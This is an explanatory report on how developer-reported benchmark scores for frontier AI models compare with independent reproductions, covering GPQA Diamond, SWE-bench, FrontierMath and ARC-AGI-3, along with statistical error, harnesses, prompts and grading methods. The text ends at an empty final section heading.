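# Developer-reported and independently reproduced benchmark scores of frontier AI models

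## Benchmark scores, who reports them, and how forecasts depend on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a rule for grading the answers. Companies and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and to follow progress from one release to the next. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks. Other organisations then run some of the same tests, and their results often differ from the company's. A *developer-reported score* is one published by the company that made the model, and an *independent score* is one from a run by anyone other than the developer.

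People on forecasting platforms and prediction markets forecast, for example, whether any model will reach a certain score by a certain date. Each such question needs a *resolution source*, the page, body or person whose figure settles it. If two sources, such as the developer and an independent evaluator, publish different scores for the same model, the choice of source can decide the outcome.

### How an answer becomes a percentage

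The multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond is simple to run. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, the evaluator puts each question and its four possible answers into a template that tells the model how to reply, for instance by ending with "Answer:" and a letter. A program then searches the reply for that letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the average over all the questions, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

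Benchmark scores depend on the format of a model's answers as well as its knowledge. Epoch AI recorded an average of 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs, below the 25% or so expected from blind guessing among four options, because replies that do not follow the required format get no points.

Other benchmarks calculate scores the same way but grade answers differently. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a suite of tests. Some benchmarks use a second language model to judge whether a free-form answer is correct, so the score can depend on which model is the judge.

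### The four main benchmarks

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is cheap to run and many organisations report it.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks. Each starts from a real issue filed on the code-sharing site GitHub against one of 12 Python projects. The model edits the code, and unit tests (small programs that check the code's behaviour) determine whether the repair works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 software developers screened the tasks. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that 5–10% of them contain errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

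Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its final answer, which scores 1 point or 0. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that, since a correction in June 2026, the benchmark has had 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, twelve of them public. The *held-out set*, the problems whose solutions and sometimes statements no AI developer has received, matters here because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it.

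ARC-AGI-3, maintained by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays as well as which levels it completes, so it is not the share of games solved. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for each completed level as (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number that a typical successful human player took on a first attempt. In ARC Prize's example, a model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 earns 25% for that level. Later levels count more than early ones, and a model that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can earn at most 66.7% for it.

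### Who publishes the number

Four kinds of organization report scores. The *developer* makes the model. The *benchmark maintainer* owns the test, keeps the problem set and usually runs the official leaderboard. An *independent evaluator* tests models made by others, often on benchmarks it didn't write. An *aggregator* republishes scores from other sources, and some also compute a *composite index*, one number that combines a model's results on many benchmarks.

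One organisation can have several of these roles, so naming Epoch AI or ARC Prize as the source of a score does not establish who ran the test. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, independently evaluates models on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and also publishes results from outside leaderboards on its benchmarking hub, though it has less insight into the methods behind those results. ARC Prize runs its official leaderboard itself, but its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also includes scores that the submitters measured themselves, most of which ARC Prize has not checked.

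A score published in a developer's own paper can still be independently measured. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper by the developers of a mathematical research system, reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

### The conditions of a run

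A model is tested inside software called a *harness* (some sources say "scaffold"), which sets the model's tools, memory, prompts and limits. A *standard harness* is one that an evaluator uses unchanged for every model so that the results are comparable. A *provider harness* uses features that the developer built for its own model, such as a way to keep the model's earlier reasoning between turns.

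Evaluators also choose the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort generally means more *test-time compute*, the computing power spent while answering, whether on longer reasoning or on several attempts. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Developers have an incentive to do this thoroughly, whereas an evaluator comparing twenty models may prefer to treat them all alike.

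The choice of harness and reasoning effort can affect scores more than the choice of model. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with a provider harness. At low effort with the standard harness, it scored 17.5%. OpenAI had argued for a provider harness that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it published its own runs of an earlier model.

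Reports should also state how many attempts a model had at each problem. *Single-attempt scoring*, written pass@1, measures how often the model solves a problem on the first try. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Together, the two runs solved eight problems, a pass@2 of 17%. The gap widens with more attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that one coding model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

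A single-attempt score can be an average over several runs. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, which gives a steadier estimate of first-try performance. ARC Prize uses only one run.

### How much of a score is chance

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. For tests on which every answer is right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

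standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 74% to 86%. The uncertainty is much larger for a score of 23 out of 48 on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the standard error is √(0.479 × 0.521/48) = 0.072, or 7.2 points, and the interval runs from 34% to 62%.

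| Test and number of scored problems | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond, 198 | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 before June 2026, 48 | 7.2 points | 5.8 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 since June 2026, 41 | 7.8 points | 6.2 points |

ARC-AGI-3 is not in the table because its games give partial credit. Miller notes that this formula tends to overstate the error for fractional scores, and that the evaluator should instead compute the error from the spread of the individual scores.

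The formula combines two errors. One comes from the choice of questions, since another 198 equally suitable questions might have been a little easier. The other is run-to-run variation, since the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these "data noise" and "prediction noise". If a developer and an independent evaluator run the same 198 questions on the same model, run-to-run variation can explain a gap between their scores, but the choice of questions cannot, because it was the same for both.

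Miller works through an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 1. A third of the variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from run-to-run variation. On 198 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points from question choice and 2.9 points from run-to-run variation. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives the 3.6 points in the table. Averaging 16 runs cuts the run-to-run part to about 0.7 points but doesn't change the 2.1 points from question choice.

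Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their test configurations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when they set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. Their strongest configuration averaged only about 64%, so this range may not apply to models that score near the top of the scale. Still, a lead of two or three points, based on one run of each coding system, is weak evidence of which system is better.

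Anyone who wants to know whether a model is good at science must allow for both run-to-run variation and the error from the choice of questions. Wang points out that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions needs to consider only the run-to-run variation. This applies to most forecasting questions about benchmarks, because they are settled by the score on those problems, whether or not the problems represent the field well.

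Published standard errors may also be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate them by 40–60%.

### Model, conditions and problems

Apart from random variation, two scores on nominally the same test can differ because the model, the testing conditions or the problems differ.

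Scores reported under one model name may come from different versions, such as a preview that a company tested before release and the version that customers later received. The test conditions may also differ, including the prompt, the grading, the service through which the evaluator reaches the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the limits on computing. Evaluations under the same benchmark name may also use different problems. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because 16 do not work reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores from before June 2026 are based on 48 private problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* keeps 41 of them, some with corrected statements or answers.

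ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The technical report of April 2026 described the public games as easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, so it is unclear whether a score on the public games would be misleadingly high or low.

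Scores can differ for several reasons at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why Epoch's FrontierMath results differed from OpenAI's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, more test-time compute, or a different subset of problems (180 versus 290). The first two are differences in test conditions and the third is a difference in the problems themselves, but the published totals alone cannot show how much each contributed.

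A gap between the developer's score and an independent one can decide how a forecasting question resolves. A hypothetical question is "Will any AI model score at least 80% on this 198-question test by 31 December?" In December, a developer reports 82% for its new model, or 162 correct answers. An independent evaluator, using a lower reasoning effort, gets 76%, or 150 correct answers. No other model comes close. The question resolves yes on the developer's figure and no on the evaluator's, though neither has made a mistake. Part of the twelve-question gap may be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for a single model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it could not distinguish the differences from chance.

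A six-point gap between the developer's figure and the evaluator's can greatly change a forecaster's score if it changes how a question resolves. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who put 90% on yes receives 0.01 if the developer's figure counts and 0.81 if the evaluator's does. If a question is to be settled only "according to official results", the forecaster has to guess both how good the models will be and how the person settling it will interpret those words. Naming the source and measure in advance can remove much of that doubt, as in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which specified Epoch AI's results page and pass@1.

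## How far developers' scores differ from independent ones on the same test

The six-point gap in that example is hypothetical. To measure real gaps, Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight models, each from a different developer.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

The comparison covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each developer, Epoch AI chose the best-performing model it had already tested. It took most of the published scores from release papers, company blog posts and model documentation. It treated its own results as a strong estimate of the true score.

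| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
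| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-values come from a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. For Llama 4 Maverick, z is 2.8/2.8, or 1.0. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least that large would occur 32% of the time. Epoch AI used the usual 5% threshold, which requires a z of at least 1.96 in either direction, and no model came close to it. It concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

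### What the z-test could miss

A gap counts as significant in this test only if it reaches nearly twice the standard error, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4, 5.5 for Llama 4 Maverick and 6.3 for Opus 4.1. If a company had added two points to its true score, the gap would almost certainly not have counted as significant.

The threshold is high because the significance test uses a standard error that mostly reflects the choice of questions. Both scores used the same questions, so that choice cannot explain a gap between them. Under the assumptions of Miller's worked example, if both sides averaged 16 runs, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.0 point, and a gap of just over two points would be significant. If the developer ran the benchmark only once, the standard error would be about 3.0 points and the threshold nearly six. A more sensitive significance test would require the number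 of runs behind each developer's score, which is not in Epoch AI's table.

Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's. This count excludes Mistral, which published no GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive but not statistically significant. The average gap is 1.1 points for the seven scores and 0.7 points with Mistral included.

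A t-test, which also uses the size of the gaps, gives a stronger result. The seven gaps are all small and fairly similar, and the 95% confidence interval for their average is 0.2 to 2.1 points (p ≈ 0.02). However, this result depends on the figure for Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to be a mistake.

### The wrong figure for Opus 4.1

The table gives 74.9% as the developer's score for Opus 4.1, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports that score for the previous model, Opus 4, without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), the company tested Opus 4.1 on GPQA Diamond with extended thinking, allowing up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The programmer Simon Willison copied the resulting score, 80.9%, from the company's launch chart (Willison, *Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025).

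If the table used Anthropic's 80.9% for Opus 4.1, the gap would be 7.7 points and the p-value about 0.02, the only significant result among the eight. That comparison might be unfair too, because Epoch AI may have measured its 73.2% without extended thinking. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1* page now gives the model 77%, which would reduce the gap to about four points. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, lists the model on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard at 76.3% with thinking, 4.6 points below Anthropic's score, and 70.0% without.

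With Opus 4.1 included at the four-point gap, the seven gaps average about 1.5 points. Without it, the other six still average about one point, but the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 2.2 points and the p-value rises to 0.06. A reasonable estimate is that developers' scores for leading models on this test in 2025 are one or two points higher than independent ones, although a gap of zero is still possible.

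Changing the independent evaluator can shift scores by about as much as the gap itself. Vals AI tested three of the same models under the same names, and scored GPT-5 at 85.6%, Llama 4 Maverick at 69.4% and Grok 4 at 88.1%. The developers' figures are 0.1 and 0.4 points higher for the first two and 0.6 points lower for Grok 4, so the average gap is almost zero. Against Epoch AI's results, the average gap for these three models is 1.5 points. Three models are too few to show which evaluator is more accurate, but a gap that disappears when the evaluator changes is weak evidence that developers inflate their scores.

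A real one-point advantage could also come from legitimate differences in settings. Epoch AI runs every model at the default temperature of its programming interface, with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question). A developer can choose the settings that suit its own model.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024

The largest gap Epoch AI has described on GPQA Diamond predates the eight-model comparison. In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65%. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points, a difference of about 20 of the 198 questions. By the z-test described above, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand.

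Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature. Vals AI lists "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest" at 59.3%, between Epoch AI's score and the developer's. If that entry is the October release, the two independent scores differ by four points and both are well below the developer's.

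This model is not in the eight-model comparison, which included only each developer's best model (Opus 4.1 for Anthropic). A sample of one leading model per developer can therefore miss a ten-point gap on the same test.

The case may have little bearing on current models. Epoch AI has since found that the prompt usually has only a small effect when modern reasoning models take simple tests such as GPQA Diamond, which was not true of earlier models. A 2026 example is consistent with this finding. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, which republishes scores from other sources, lists Epoch AI's result for Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning effort as 93.1%, while the developer, Moonshot AI, reported 93.5%. At low effort, the model scored 84.9% in Epoch AI's runs, so a comparison that ignored reasoning effort could have shown a gap of 8.6 points instead of 0.4.

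Scores on GPQA Diamond are now so high that large gaps between developers' and independent results are hardly possible. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.1% at maximum effort, or about eight wrong answers out of 198. A perfect score reported by the developer would be only about four points higher. Close agreement in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of careful reporting than it would have been in 2024.

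### Government tests of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so outside evaluators can run it on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this with several Chinese models. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the settings that the company recommends. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

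These results support the view that developers' GPQA scores are accurate, but the checks were not blind. CAISI reproduced the scores to rule out errors in its own setup. An evaluator with that aim will first look for a fault in its own configuration if it gets a lower score than the developer, but it has less reason to look if the scores match. Epoch AI says that evaluators who access a model through outside hosting companies similarly experiment until they can replicate known scores. This is a sensible way to find technical faults, but it makes the final scores more likely to agree with the developer's.

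CAISI's success also depended on using a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its three mathematics benchmarks, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. Independent evaluators can also get different results for the same model. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.0 points, whereas Vals AI lists it at 85.6%. Z.ai's own score is presumably close to CAISI's, since CAISI reproduced it, which would put it about six points above the Vals AI score.

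CAISI found that the choice of benchmarks made a larger difference. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, which it had chosen before seeing any results, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
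| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI produced all of these scores itself. The models are nearly level on public science and mathematics tests, but DeepSeek V4 Pro is 16 or 17 points behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose problems are not public. DeepSeek's report includes neither benchmark. A developer's report can thus contain only accurate scores and still, because of which tests it includes, make the model look several months more advanced than a broader set of tests would.

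Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

### Academic replications

Academic researchers have mostly checked a different kind of claim, that a new training method improves a model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published models on six mathematics benchmarks. They used the same software and type of hardware throughout and tuned the sampling settings for each model. They ran the three smallest benchmarks ten times and the others three times. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, some of the original papers had averaged scores over 64 attempts per question, while others had used only one.

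Several of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and added reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. The developers of one group, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10–15% on the AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues obtained these averages, with standard deviations across runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
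|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 75.0 ± 3.3 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 73.0 ± 5.7 | 53.7 ± 0.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 69.2 ± 5.5 | 51.8 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 55.5 ± 1.1 |

None of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR, another model trained from that starting model by reinforcement learning, was the only one with robust gains across the benchmarks. Two others, II-Thought and FastCuRL, did somewhat better on AIME 2024 but did not improve significantly on the newer AIME 2025 questions. The authors interpret this as overfitting to the older test. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, were much more robust. For example, OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared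 with 12.3% for the model it was built on.

Chance can produce a large apparent gain on tests this small, since ten points on AIME 2024 is three questions. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the test 20 times on each of nine models, changing only the random seed that governs sampling, each model's scores had a standard deviation of between 5 and 15 points. Switching among five computing clusters changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for a larger DeepSeek model. A careful replication could therefore differ from a published score by several points even if the original work contained no error.

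These figures do not apply directly to the scores that large AI companies publish, because the models were small and GPQA Diamond has more than six times as many questions as AIME 2024. The figures mainly show that a difference between two models can fail to replicate even when each score was measured honestly.

### Which scores anyone checks

Most published scores have no independent counterpart. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% of which had results from only one party. Only 180 combinations (0.4%) had both a developer's score and an outside one. Any estimate of the typical gap across benchmarks has to come from that small fraction.

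Reuel and colleagues also compared scores in 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 cases, or 52%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because it includes disagreements between two outside evaluators and doesn't show whose score was higher. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. In Miller's example, two single runs of the same model on GPQA Diamond would differ by more than five points about one time in five.

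The same survey suggests that independent checks are scarcest on more complicated tests. Only the developer had reported 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agentic results are also the hardest to repeat. Reuel and colleagues found that none of them included both a description of the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The GPQA average is therefore a poor guide to SWE-bench Verified or ARC-AGI-3, where the harness can create much larger gaps, or to OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, where the model version was also in question.

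*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found a third-party evaluation in only eight. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the scores for competing models came from other reports. A score that appears in several companies' tables may therefore come from a single run by the original developer, so its repetition is not evidence that anyone has confirmed it.

Organisations that run independent tests choose models and benchmarks for their own purposes. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main AI companies, and also tests the best models with downloadable weights and leading models from outside the United States. It cannot test models that a company uses only internally. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks that feed into its composite index. Epoch AI runs 13 of these itself, four of which are versions of FrontierMath.

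CAISI has concentrated on prominent Chinese models. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. CAISI's DeepSeek and GLM reports include American models for comparison, but it set out to reproduce only the Chinese developers' scores.

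Timing also limits how many scores can be compared. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), independent checks of leading models arrive weeks to months after release, so for a while the developer's score may be the only one. Evaluators also drop tests that have become too easy. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the best record of paired scores, on new models, so there will be fewer GPQA Diamond pairs for future releases.

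## Prompts, grading and API access

Even on a test as simple as GPQA Diamond, two evaluators who put the same question to the same model can differ at every step. Each writes a prompt, chooses the model's settings, sends the request to a company that hosts the model, finds the answer in the reply and grades it. If no reply arrives, the evaluator also has to decide how to score the question.

### Prompts and settings

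All evaluators use the same GPQA questions and the same four options for each, but they write their own instructions. Epoch AI compared the GPQA code in four public test libraries, two of which OpenAI published.

| Library | Instructions around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step; no fixed answer format | None | 0 (for models reached through an API) |
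| OpenAI simple-evals | Think step by step; give the letter in a fixed format on the last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Give the answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | Give the letter in a fixed format on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

In simple-evals, reasoning models get no system message, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get a one-line message, and two older Claude models get a long one. OpenAI's two libraries differ in prompt wording and temperature, so "OpenAI's GPQA settings" would not identify a single setup. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, whereas at 1.0 it samples tokens in proportion to its own probabilities.

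Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores from a single setup varied by about as much, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one prompt over another, though it was too small to detect an effect of one or two points.

Evaluators also set temperature differently. Epoch AI uses the default for each model's API (application programming interface, through which software sends requests to a model). Artificial Analysis uses 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

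A developer may consider an evaluator's sampling settings wrong for its model. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported unexpected benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of these cases to wrong sampling settings. In response, the company made its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) lists a temperature of 0.6 for its own run of the model. Neither company has published a comparison of the two settings, so the effect on Vals AI's scores is unknown.

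### Finding the answer in the reply

A model's reply to a GPQA question can contain pages of reasoning, and the evaluator's program has to find the answer letter in it. Most programs use a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The strict answer format that put Yi-34B-Chat below the 25% expected from guessing did the same to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and open-mistral-7b, for which Epoch AI recorded 15% and 13%. If a model scores 15% by guessing, the program must have failed to read the answer in about 40% of its replies, since 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The share is higher if the model knew some of the answers.

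A grading program can also find the answer and still mark it wrongly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tests and asked each model to end its replies with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They compared the marks from pattern matching with those from a large grading model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On GPQA, pattern matching marked only 68% of replies correctly.

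Pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's average score on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points. Of these, 23.3 came from answers that the program found but failed to match with the key, and 0.5 came from replies in which it found no answer. An exact comparison rejects, for example, a correct letter followed by extra words. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose six. An evaluator who read a few dozen replies would probably notice a fault this large and correct the pattern, so the drop is best seen as showing the risk of running a test without checking the output.

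If a grading program finds no answer in a model's reply, it needs a fallback rule. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined these rules in eight published benchmarks that use images. In one, MMAD, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's official program picks the option closest in spelling to the reply, which was "Yes", so it marked the reply correct. Other benchmarks pick an option at random or count the reply as wrong.

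Hasan and Lwowski scored the same stored replies using different fallback rules for unreadable ones. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% on MMAD with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% under the same two rules. Three other models answered with readable letters and got the same score under every rule.

Neither rule was accurate. Hasan and Lwowski checked 110 of the unreadable replies by hand and found that the model had chosen an option in 23% of them, but the closest-spelling rule had marked 72% as correct. Counting every unreadable reply as wrong was unfair to the model in 17% of cases, where it had given the right answer in words.

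All five models were small, and Pixtral gave unreadable replies to 29% of the questions and Llama to 37%. Leading models rarely do this, so the fallback rule should hardly affect their scores. Long reasoning causes a different problem, because a model may mention several letters before its final answer. Hasan and Lwowski found that taking the first matching letter instead of the last changed one reasoning model's score by 9.5 points, even though every reply contained a readable answer.

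### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, differences of this kind led to a public dispute over MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran a leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA models scored far below the figures in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences in how three programs scored answers to the same questions.

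The test creators' original program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the most likely letter as its answer. Stanford's HELM program took the most likely next token from the model's whole vocabulary, so a model could lose the point if an unrelated word was more likely than the correct letter. EleutherAI's program, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each a letter and the text after it.

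| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with EleutherAI's program than with the benchmark's original program, which put it behind Falcon-40B. The weaker GPT-NeoX-20B scored seven points higher with EleutherAI's program. Meta had used code adapted from the original, so its figure and the leaderboard's could both be correct. EleutherAI then changed its program to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun the models.

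Developers continued to choose their own methods. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) listed non-standard prompts among the reasons MMLU scores were hard to compare, and cited Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. Methods based on probabilities have since become less practical because developers of proprietary models do not always disclose them, so evaluators of those models usually have to work from the text of the reply.

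### Grading by a second model

Pattern matching works poorly when a correct answer can take many forms. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a second language model to check whether each reply agrees with the reference answer. In tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a second model plays the customer, so the choice of that model affects the conversation itself.

Scores depend heavily on the quality of the grading model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen-3 model graded 65.9% of GPQA replies correctly, slightly worse than pattern matching, while the 14-billion-parameter version reached 95.3%. The larger model's remaining errors cancel out if it wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, but they shift the score by nearly five points if they all go in the same direction.

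A model used as a grader may favour replies from its own family. To limit this bias in its workplace test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same grader handles a given check in the scoring rubric for every tested model. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, Artificial Analysis uses a single model to compare each answer with the key.

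Ordinary grading programs also contain errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem. It regraded the models' saved solutions and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, which counts for 2.1 percentage points of a score based on 48 problems.

### Companies that host the model

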